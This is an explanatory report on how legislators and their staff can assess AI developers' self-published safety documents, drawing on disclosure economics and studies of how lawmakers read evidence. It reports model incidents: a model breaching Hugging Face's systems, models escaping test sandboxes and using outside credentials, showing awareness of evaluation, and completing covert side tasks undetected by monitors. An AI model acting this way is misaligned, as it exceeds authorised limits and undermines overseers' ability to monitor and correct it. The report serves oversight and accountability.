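# How legislators judge AI safety documents they cannot inspect

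## What do AI developers' safety documents say, and what would it take to check them?

Developers, the companies that build and train AI models, publish documents describing how they test their models and how dangerous they judge the models to be. A typical document addresses whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or act against the instructions of the people running it. The developer chooses and runs most of the tests, interprets the results, and decides what to publish. Some laws now require developers to publish these documents, but the developers still write them themselves.

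Legislators who write AI laws have few detailed accounts of the newest models besides developers' safety documents. Most have no technical training, and they cannot inspect the models or the test results themselves. To judge these documents, they need to know what each type contains and what evidence would show whether any given sentence is true.

### The documents

The model card is the oldest of the common types. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) dates the idea to 2018 and describes the card as a short text that explains what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. A recent example is *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for a model that Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, released in September. It recommends the model for software engineering and other multi-step work, warns that it may hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), and compares its safety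 scores with those of the previous version. The new model did 5.4 percentage points worse on an automated safety test across several languages. Google DeepMind calls the change slight and says that staff who reviewed the flagged answers found mostly false alarms or nothing egregious. Readers have to consult the card for the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, for the training data, the hardware and the safety policies.

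A system card is longer and covers more. Sidhpurwala and colleagues write that Meta formalised the idea, arguing that risk arises from the data, the model and the finished product together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens by reporting that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, given the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The same overview reports that Astra keeps within its authorised limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but is harder to monitor. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and logged six changes to it that month, including a correction to health-test scores that a misconfigured evaluation had produced. An aide who quotes from a system card should note the date of the copy.

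The title of a safety document is a poor guide to its contents. xAI titled a 2026 document *Grok 4.20 System Card* but calls it a "model card" in the second paragraph. For its Gemini 4 Argon model, Google issued a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety and security report, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models at once.

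In a safety framework, a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, does this in a table. One row covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans safeguards including classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways round the screening. Another column lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do but says it cannot commit to doing alone. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and describes the goals in its accompanying roadmap as "not hard commitments".

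OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" threshold, and during development too for models that reach its "Critical" threshold. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The rewrite came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Incident reports, in which a developer describes something that went wrong with a model, have the least settled form of the four types. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covers the breach along with early evidence about Astra's abilities and the company's work on stronger safeguards. Developers describe other incidents in a passage of a longer document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)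 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside testing partner saw Mythos exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment for the test, and read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

### Who reads them in a legislature

In the US Congress, members rarely have time to read a 200-page system card. Each member's personal staff follow several subjects at once, read summaries and brief the member before a vote or hearing. Committee staff are more specialised. They write hearing questions, draft letters to companies and negotiate the text of bills. Two support bodies serve Congress as a whole. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings and answers members' requests, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office, examines federal agencies and programmes, often at a committee's request.

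These people use the documents for three kinds of decision, one of which is how to word a bill. A bill has to define which models it covers and what their developers must do, and its drafters can borrow wording from a published framework, but the developer may later change that wording. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI-driven research because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean either faster gains in AI capability or more productive researchers. In May it revised its threshold for novel biological weapons. A bill that copied the March text would have put into law a definition that Anthropic had since replaced.

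Committees also use the documents to question companies, usually by comparing what a developer promised with what it did. And members vote on who may regulate AI, whether a federal agency, the states (California already has a Transparency in Frontier AI Act), or in effect the developers themselves. A member who finds the voluntary documents convincing has less reason to create a regulator, so misreading them can do more damage in these votes than in a single hearing.

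### What "cannot inspect" means

None of these offices can normally inspect the models the documents describe, because they do not have the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret, partly to prevent theft. Some other developers publish theirs, but a congressional office would still need computers and engineers to use them.

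Outsiders also cannot examine unreleased models, and much of the evidence concerns them. The public never had access to the model that breached Hugging Face. According to Anthropic, most of the specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 for help with biological and chemical weapons used an earlier "helpful-only" version, from which the company had removed the training to refuse harmful requests.

Developers also withhold logs, the stored records of what a model did and wrote. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reports that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can see the ratio but not the tasks, the flags or the transcripts. Developers have a fair reason to withhold many test questions too. A model trained on the questions can answer from memory, and a published test on how to evade the screening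 of DNA orders would help people trying to evade it.

The last gap in what outsiders can see is internal discussion. According to OpenAI's 2025 framework update, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the findings and advises on whether a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders learn the decision but rarely the argument behind it. Published text can also be incomplete. Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports to protect details of its training methods and of the organisations it works with.

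All this describes the ordinary position. A committee can demand records, and a developer can invite testers in.

### Four kinds of claim

The missing material matters a great deal for some claims in safety documents and not at all for others. The claims fall into four kinds, based on what it would take to verify them.

Anyone can check **claims about publication and promises** against the public record without technical knowledge. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI promised details of Astra's safety testing in a system card at launch, and both the model and the card came out two days later. Google pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limits and risk assessments, but Fortune (2025) found that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model still had no model card a week after a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming". Google now keeps a dated public list, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*,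 though the dates may be those of the latest updates rather than first publication. This kind of check can confirm that a document exists but not that its contents are right.

**Claims about a released product** need to be tested, and an outsider with an account and some skill can do this. But it is hard to be sure that the outsider and the developer are testing the same thing. OpenAI reports high scores for Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, but it measured them on the model without the extra filters that protect the product. A customer who tries the same attacks is testing the model and the filters together, so the result neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's scores. Checking those scores requires access to the model without the filters, which customers do not have.

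Checking **claims about internal events or unreleased models** requires the company's records, or access that the company grants. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that tests it ran after the Hugging Face incident indicated that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. To check this, an investigator would want the model involved, the safeguards as they stood at the time and the records of those tests. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 are hard to check for the same reason. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of them, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Three outside bodies tested the model before release: the UK's AI Security Institute,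 Frontier Design and METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their testing has some value, but it does not mean that any of them repeated this test.

Even complete records would not establish how such a model behaves in ordinary use. The new models more often produced text expressing suspicion that they were being evaluated than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

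**Forecasts and judgements of risk** therefore cannot yet be verified, but readers can examine the reasoning behind them. Google DeepMind judges Gemini 3.8 Flash "unlikely" to reach any of its danger thresholds, on the grounds that Gemini 3.7 Flash did not reach them and the new model is not materially more capable in the relevant areas. A reader can ask how large a gain would have counted as material. Specialists can go further by applying formal review methods. Barrett (2026) used one, Assurance 2.0, to examine a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) based on the claim that a model lacks the ability to scheme against its overseers.

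Mowshowitz made a rougher check of this kind using published material. Anthropic's framework sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic concluded in its card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not crossed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, written as thezvi, Mowshowitz pointed to an estimate that progress was running at 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. He argued that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling because that range includes 2. By his account, Anthropic stated in a securities filing the day after the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. The filing does not prove him right about Mythos 5.2, but the dispute is about a definition and a margin of error, and a careful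 reader without technical training can follow both.

One sentence may contain more than one kind of claim. OpenAI's statement that Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor, meaning that it acts more as its developer intends, is a judgement based partly on the internal simulation on 54,000 tasks. Anyone checking the simulation would need its records, and whether it justifies the word "better" would still be open to argument.

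### One system card, sorted

Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 contains clear examples of all four. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights, but Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards, while Mythos goes to vetted users.

| Anthropic's statement | Kind of claim | What would verify it |
|---|---|---|
| "We publish a system card alongside each model release" | Publication and promises | The release date of each model, set beside the date of its card |
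| Fable 5.1 lets users at every access level search source code for vulnerabilities | Released product | A trial by an outsider with an ordinary account |
| Mythos 5.1 worked around restrictions in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" | Internal events | Anthropic's logs and its monitoring method |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour is "low rather than very low" | Judgement of risk | Nothing yet; readers can examine the reasoning |

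An intern could check the publication claim in an afternoon. Checking the claim about Fable would take a programmer and a piece of code with a known flaw. The programmer would also need to note the date of the test, because developers adjust their safeguards. For example, in early testing of Fable 5.2, released that November, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1.

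The 0.01% figure is among the hardest of the four to use, though it sounds the most precise. It means fewer than one in ten thousand, which could be up to 100 cases in a million completions (single outputs of the model) or up to 10,000 in a hundred million. The rate also includes only the cases Anthropic caught, so it depends on how well the monitor works. In the same card, Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Before relying on the figure, a committee would need to ask how many completions Anthropic monitored and how often the monitor misses deliberately planted misbehaviour.

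Much of the card is of this sort, because Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. The newer documents have the same problem. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the company's risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

Anthropic says it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Legislators cannot measure the risk independently, but they can ask which incidents changed the company's mind, why those incidents justified raising the rating by one step rather than two, and what finding would have stopped the release.

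## How much can a legislator learn from reading a safety report alone?

A favourable statement in a safety report is evidence only to the extent that the developer would have been less likely to make it if it were false. If a developer would say its safeguards work whether or not they do, a legislator learns nothing from the statement. Few developers are that indifferent to the truth, so most reports carry some information, and a legislator can estimate roughly how much using simple probability.

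Suppose a Senate aide is 70% confident that a safeguard works, such as a filter meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. The developer would report success 95% of the time if the filter works and 80% of the time if it does not. (These figures are illustrative.) The second figure is high because the developer's own staff choose the tests, interpret the borderline results and want to release the model. Out of 1,000 such safeguards, the aide expects 700 to work. Developers report success for 665 of these and for 240 of the 300 that do not work. About 73.5% of the 905 favourable reports are therefore true, so reading one raises the aide's confidence by about 3.5 percentage points.

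Now suppose an outsider checks the filter with a test that passes 90% of sound safeguards and 20% of unsound ones. It passes 630 of the 700 sound safeguards and 60 of the 300 unsound ones, so a pass raises the probability that the filter is sound from 70% to about 91%. Although the outside test is slightly worse than the developer at recognising sound safeguards, it is far more useful to the aide because it seldom passes unsound ones.

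A report of failure from the same developer changes the aide's confidence more than nine times as much as a favourable report does. The developer would report failure for 35 of the 700 working safeguards and 60 of the other 300, so such a report cuts the aide's confidence that the safeguard works from 70% to about 37%. An aide with an hour to spend on a system card should therefore look first for admissions of problems, such as OpenAI's statement that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

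### Cheap talk

The gap between the 95% and the 80% depends partly on how far the developer's interests differ from the reader's. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models how such differences affect cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that are free to make and that the listener cannot check. In the model, a well-informed sender makes a statement, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and takes that into account.

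*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains that a sender can tell a receiver the whole truth and be believed if they want the same thing, but the receiver can learn nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed. Sobel and Crawford showed that when interests only partly align, the sender can credibly report only which of several broad categories the truth falls into.

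Suppose the danger from a model lies somewhere between 0 and 100, every value is equally likely, and the developer wants Congress to act as if the danger were 10 points lower than it is. If Congress believed exact scores, the developer would report 50 for a true 60. Congress would learn to add the 10 back, the developer would then have a reason to subtract 20, and exact scores would become meaningless. The developer can still credibly report whether the danger is below or above 70. Congress responds to "below 70" as if the danger were 35 and to "above 70" as if it were 85. A developer whose model scores exactly 70 would like a response of 60, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong category. If the developer wanted to shift the response by only 5 points, it could credibly report one of three categories. If it wanted a shift of 25 points or more, Congress could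 learn nothing from its statement.

Developers do report risk in broad categories, as Anthropic did when it moved from "very low" to "low". Honest uncertainty would produce the same coarse wording, so the wording doesn't prove that anyone slanted the judgement. The model is more useful for deciding which topics to trust a developer on. Developers and legislators both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they may disagree about delays, legal liability and whether to create a regulator. A statement that legislators can't check therefore deserves more belief when it concerns a flaw the developer wants other companies to fix than when it concerns whether the industry needs a new law.

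People in laboratory experiments are somewhat more honest than the model implies. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, found that players shared less information as their interests diverged, but that senders consistently revealed more than they would have if they cared only about their payoffs. Farrell and Rabin, in a survey of the subject, suspect that most information sharing does not depend on the costly signals that economists have studied most closely. So a legislator would be wrong to dismiss a safety report just because its author has an interest in it.

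### The disclosure argument

Cheap talk covers statements that nobody can check. Two economists reached a much more hopeful result for statements that outsiders can check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box of up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may print it on the box, print something vaguer, or leave the box blank, but may not lie.

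A seller with a full box will label it, because buyers would otherwise assume it holds an average number of apples. The remaining unlabelled boxes then hold fewer apples on average, so the seller with 90 apples has a reason to label too, then the seller with 80, and so on. Eventually, buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty and that "at least six" means exactly six. Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman left out any long-term relationship between buyer and seller to give the seller the strongest possible reason to hide bad quality, and the seller in his model still disclosed everything.

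Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled the same idea as what he called a persuasion game, with a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator as one example. The regulator treats any gap in the firm's disclosure with "extreme skepticism", so the firm does best to disclose everything. Applied to AI, the argument implies that even a developer with mediocre safety results will publish them, because silence would look worse. Legislators would only need to be suspicious and able to check what the developer does state, without access to the company's logs.

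### Do the assumptions hold for AI documents?

Grossman's argument requires claims that outsiders can easily check after the sale. He noted that anyone can measure a diamond's weight, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to check. The release date of a system card is like the diamond's weight. OpenAI's statement that Astra is "better aligned" is closer to the doctor's claim, and so, for anyone without the logs, is Anthropic's 0.01% figure.

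The buyer must also know whether the seller has the information. In the apple example, everyone knows that the seller has counted, and Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." Legislators usually cannot verify that claim when a developer makes it. If a system card contains no result for some danger, the developer may have run the test and disliked the outcome, or may never have run it.

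This uncertainty greatly weakens the argument. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely and one seller in five has never counted and cannot prove it. Buyers can no longer assume a blank box is empty, because its seller may not know what is inside. Sellers who did count therefore leave the label off any box with fewer than about 31 apples, and buyers value a blank box as if it held about 31 apples. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken study this kind of doubt in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*. Their example is Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general who in 2007 repeatedly told senators that he could not recall details of the dismissal of several federal prosecutors. They write that his motives were still unclear ten years later.

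Companies may also stay silent because disclosure is costly, which is part of why AI developers withhold test questions and training details. If labelling a box costs as much as ten apples are worth, sellers with fewer than 20 leave it blank even though all of them have counted. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines both problems in one model, in which the sender knows the cost of disclosure and the audience has to guess it. A silent company may then have bad news, or good news that is expensive to reveal. The paper also shows that, contrary to a common belief, full disclosure is possible even when it is costly. If very bad outcomes are common enough, silence makes a firm look so dangerous that all firms may disclose.

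Bertomeu and colleagues applied the model to earnings forecasts by company managers and found that managers volunteer a good deal of bad news, which would not happen in a model with one fixed cost. AI developers volunteer some too, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3.8 Flash's lower safety score. Readers can learn about a particular problem from such an admission, but they cannot infer that the developer has admitted everything.

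Milgrom also assumed a single scale from bad news to good, but a developer writes one system card for customers, investors and governments, who rank the news differently. A model's skill at finding security flaws may attract a corporate customer and alarm a senator. The skeptical legislator therefore cannot be sure which results the developer regarded as unfavourable and had a reason to leave out.

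The record suggests that unravelling in AI is far from complete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that technical categories of information were present more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones were often present less than half the time. The gaps vary from card to card, and the study singles out OpenAI's card for GPT-5 for its extensive safety evaluations and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 for its detail. California's legislature similarly found in its 2025 transparency law, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that not all developers provided reporting that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

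A report with every heading filled in may also fail to show that the testing was good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting test results, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers may present a high score for completeness as evidence of good testing when it shows only that they filled in the form.

### One published pass

A developer can mislead a reader who has limited time without stating anything false. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can take in only a few of the facts a seller holds, the seller will report the most favourable ones. His buyer is not deceived, because he knows how many facts there are and assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst one reported. An aide reading a summary of a 217-page report often does not know how many facts the developer had to choose from.

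In the earlier hypothetical example, an outside test wrongly passes 20% of unsound safeguards. If the safeguard does not work and five outsiders each test it independently, the chance that all five correctly fail it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. There is therefore about a 67% chance of at least one false pass. The developer can then practise selective disclosure, publishing the favourable results and omitting the unfavourable ones without stating anything untrue.

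How much the aide can learn from the published pass depends almost entirely on the results the aide has not seen. The possibilities below start again from 70%.

| What the aide knows about the pass | Confidence that the safeguard works |
|---|---|
| It is the only test | 91% |
| There were five tests, and the developer would have published any pass | 78% |
| There were five tests, and the other four were fails | 0.3% |
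| There were five tests, and the other four were also passes | More than 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Real tests of one safeguard often miss the same problems, for example because they all use English prompts, and then five passes may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Either way, an aide who can get only one more fact from a developer should ask how many tests there were and what happened in the others.

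Incomplete information can still help readers if someone other than the seller decides what it contains. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants worked through three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could hand the decision to an AI system from a pool of ten, some of them poor. Participants who saw each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its training data, avoided poor systems much more often than those who saw neither. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it shrank when poor systems dominated the pool.

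The accuracy scores in that experiment were truthful, and the researchers chose which measure to show. Erlei and colleagues point out that developers can choose what to include in their model cards, so the result applies better to reports with required contents than to those whose contents the developer picks.

### How people read silence

The disclosure argument depends on readers treating missing information as bad news, and experiments suggest that many people do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reveals it truthfully or stays silent. A receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, while senders earn more when the guess is high.

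If unravelling worked, senders would reveal every number from 2 up, and receivers would guess 1 when a sender stayed silent. A completely trusting receiver would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. Even if senders withheld both 1s and 2s, the right guess would be only 1.5.

In practice, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers guessed too high when the sender was silent. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed, which helps to explain the result. Senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, and those who expected high guesses withheld more. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many of them believed that silent senders had better numbers than they really did, which made it profitable for senders to stay silent.

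The mistake persisted when receivers did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Legislators are in a similar position, since they rarely learn what a developer left out of a report, and almost never soon after reading it. They have advantages over laboratory subjects, such as staff, colleagues with opposing views and time to think, so the experiment cannot show how large their error would be. But the game was also much easier than judging a system card, because the receiver knew that the sender had a number and could see at once that it was missing, while a reader of a long report has to notice the gap first.

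An article about voluntary disclosure on the economics site VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers to "understand the sound of silence". Policymakers themselves need help noticing what an AI safety report leaves out. A staff member can provide some of that help by listing the results a report ought to contain before reading it.

### When can a listener rely on a better-informed speaker?

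In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins call a voter competent if more information would not have changed the voter's choice. Their model also suits anyone else choosing between two options on someone's advice, such as a legislator deciding how to vote on a bill. By their standard, a senator can vote competently on an AI bill without understanding how AI models work.

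According to Lupia's (2004) slides, *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, a speaker can persuade a listener without outside help only if the listener believes that the speaker has relevant knowledge and that the two of them probably share an interest in the choice. "Probably" here means with a probability above one half. A knowledgeable speaker tells the truth when their interests align and lies when they conflict, so if conflict is more likely, the advice is more often wrong than right.

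These are conditions for persuasion, and a persuaded listener can still choose badly. To choose well, a listener needs correct beliefs about the speaker, unless the listener already knows enough to decide alone. No one doubts that developers know more about their models than Congress does, but the danger is that legislators will overestimate how far developers share their interests. That mistake is easy to make when a company writes sincerely about catastrophic risk in one chapter and about its own product's safeguards in the next.

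The model includes three outside forces that can take the place of shared interests. The first is verification, a chance that the listener will learn the truth before choosing. The second is a penalty for lying, which works if it outweighs what the speaker would gain from the deception. Federal law, for example, punishes some false statements to Congress. The third is effort that burdens the speaker and that the listener can observe.

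Costly effort is the easiest of these to misread. Producing a 217-page report takes money and staff, but a developer with weak safeguards can afford it as easily as one with strong safeguards. The spending shows that the developer cares what readers do. An action that is riskier for a developer with something to hide, such as letting in an outside tester who is free to publish a failure, is better evidence.

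Lupia and McCubbins tested these conditions on people who earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails". In some trials, hidden rolls of a die determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether the adviser earned money from the player's success or failure. In others, the experimenters added a penalty for lying or a chance of verification. The model predicted that players would follow advice and choose well if the penalty or the chance of verification was large enough, and otherwise would not. Lupia concludes from the range of experiments that people can choose competently without knowing the details. However, everyone agrees on the result after a coin toss, which is often not true of a dispute about AI risk.

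### Does reputation keep developers honest?

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the developer deals with its readers only once. Real developers publish a system card every few months, testify to the same committees and sell to the same customers, so a reputation for false reports would hurt them. This is the best reply to the gloomier results above. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied how reputation can make firms keep their promises even when no court or regulator enforces them. A firm that expects profitable repeat business risks losing it by cheating.

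Lying is unprofitable for a developer if the chance of exposure, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the gain from the lie. If a false statement is worth $100 million to a developer and exposure would cost it $1 billion, the chance of exposure has to be above 10% to make the lie unprofitable.

A legislator can rely quite heavily on a company's concern for its reputation when a false statement is likely to be exposed. Thousands of programmers will quickly notice if Fable cannot search source code for flaws, and journalists noticed when Google's promised model card did not appear. Exposure is much less likely for a claim about an internal simulation, because it depends on a leak, an investigation or an outside tester. The timing of exposure also matters, because a company rushing to release a model before its competitors may care more about this quarter than about its standing in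 three years.

Concern for its reputation discourages a developer from making false statements more than from leaving things out. A reader who discovers an unpublished bad result can accuse the developer of poor judgement, but not of lying, and the developer can often give a respectable reason for the omission. Vague language offers similar protection, because a claim that a risk is "low" is hard to prove wrong.

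*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that as AI products gain users, their makers have an incentive to cultivate signs of trustworthiness rather than provide information that users can verify. The paper is about the answers that AI systems give to users, but customers may also reward a developer for a polished safety report if few of them check its contents.

If a developer underestimates the risk that its model will cause a catastrophe, its reputation will suffer only after the catastrophe has happened, which is too late to prevent the harm.

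## How do lawmakers and their staff judge technical claims in practice?

Few congressional offices have the time or training to work out how far to discount a developer's favourable results. In a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff, 81% called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had. Kornberg and Kinsella cite the survey in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. They blame the shortage of expertise mainly on cuts Congress made to its own budget. Committees have lost more than 1,000 staff positions in three decades, and the staff of the House science committee shrank by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016. Only 2% of congressional staff have PhDs.

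The survey predates the first model cards, so it describes general conditions rather than satisfaction with advice on AI. Some of those conditions have since improved. For example, GAO's science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023.

*Building a 21st Century Congress*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, drew on interviews, surveys and focus groups with more than 140 people, including former members of Congress, staff, scientists and lobbyists. Offices often rely on committee staff to evaluate technical information and find outside experts. Staff said the best outside material was often short, timely, regular and written for them. Other material came from a biased source, left the policy implications unclear, or was too dense to use quickly. A company's two-page summary would suit a busy aide better than the full system card, but it would also make selective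 disclosure easier.

Legislators often decide on texts they have barely read. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) quotes Senator Jon Tester complaining that he received a 479-page tax bill a few hours before the vote. In 1971 the Texas House unanimously passed a resolution commending Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control". The sponsor had introduced it as a prank.

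When Congress cannot evaluate a technology itself, it may accept the seller's account. Between 2005 and 2011, it spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of cameras, radars and sensors that Boeing built along the border. Boeing had not tested the system adequately, and it did not work properly. According to the Brennan Center, there was evidence of technical problems as early as 2007, but nobody appears to have raised the problems during oversight. Congress evidently relied on Boeing's assurances, including 2007 testimony that the fence would use "proven technology".

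Members can question such assurances at hearings, but what they learn depends on whom they invite. In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You studied 74,077 congressional hearings from 1961 to 2018 and measured how much of each witness's testimony consisted of falsifiable statements about the policy under discussion. Officials from government agencies and researchers from think tanks scored highest, while private citizens tended to describe their own experience. Witnesses made more falsifiable statements when more members attended and spoke, and fewer when the committee was more polarised. Committees sought out analytical witnesses more often when exploring a subject than when promoting a bill. A committee that wants to test a developer's claims will therefore probably learn more before its members have taken sides on a bill.

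### What state lawmakers want to know about AI

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed US state legislators about AI in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They invited 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices responded, or about 2%. The respondents resembled state legislators in general on several measures, though Republicans were overrepresented, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

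Republicans and Democrats differed most over whether to listen to companies. When ranking seven sources of advice on AI policy, Republicans placed private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On specific questions about ethics or security, the parties ranked academics almost the same. About 45% of respondents said they would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. Both parties may therefore support making developers write safety documents but disagree about how much to believe them.

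Jacobson and colleagues also describe how Idaho legislators handled a technical claim they could not agree on. A 2019 bill covered the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters of the bill argued that the software could be racially biased. A defence lawyers' representative called this "a theoretical potential problem" and said the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. The sponsor, Representative Chaney, began to argue instead that nobody outside could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept one giving the public access to the documents behind it, and passed the bill unanimously. That left whoever later read the documents to judge whether the software was biased.

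### Getting a legislator's attention

Experiments can show more directly what influences politicians. The main ones did not use AI safety documents, so they offer only indirect evidence about how legislators read a system card. They also measure different outcomes, and a message that attracts attention may not change the reader's beliefs or votes.

The experiment closest to this subject measured state legislative offices' attention to emails about AI policy. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and the control emails described only the organisation. The researchers then counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28%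 and stories increased it by 34%.

These are relative increases. If the control email had drawn 100 responses, the expert information would have drawn about 128 from the same number of offices, and the story about 134. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two approaches worked equally well. Emails that presented AI as an ethical issue also did as well as those that presented it as a technological competition.

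The same two researchers advise people trying to influence AI policy that "facts and arguments are only part of the case" (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, LSE, 2024). Facts and arguments may also be only part of what readers take from a long safety report. An aide who skims Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 may well remember that the model got out of its sandbox but forget how often the company caught such behaviour.

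Legislators and staff who click on a link may still reject what they read. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories meant to build support for early childcare policies could instead reduce it among state legislators.

### Reading numbers that conflict with one's views

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested whether politicians can read a simple table correctly when they dislike the answer. They invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part. One group saw satisfaction figures for two fictitious schools. At the first, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 dissatisfied. At the second, 47 were satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The first school had more satisfied parents, but the second performed better because a higher proportion of its parents were satisfied.

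When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors chose correctly, and their political views made no significant difference. The researchers gave other councillors the same numbers but called one school public and the other private, a distinction that divides Danish politicians. Across this test and a similar one on road maintenance, 84–98% of councillors read the table correctly when the result suited their views, compared with 38–61% of those whose views conflicted most with it.

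More evidence did not help in a third experiment, where councillors compared public and private rehabilitation centres using one, three or five rows of data, all favouring the same centre. When the private centre did better, the gap in accuracy between councillors who liked the result and those who disliked it grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five, mainly because those who liked the result became more accurate. When the public centre did better, the growth in the gap was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that extra data failed to close the gap than that it widened it.

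The councillors may not have been misreading the tables, since someone with long experience of private schools might reasonably give that experience more weight than a few survey responses. Baekgaard and colleagues accept that this could explain the first two experiments, but they think it less likely because they had asked the councillors to judge only from the figures shown. It also does not easily explain why more data failed to help. The councillors were mostly part-time politicians answering a survey with nothing at stake, so a member of Congress preparing for a hearing may take more care.

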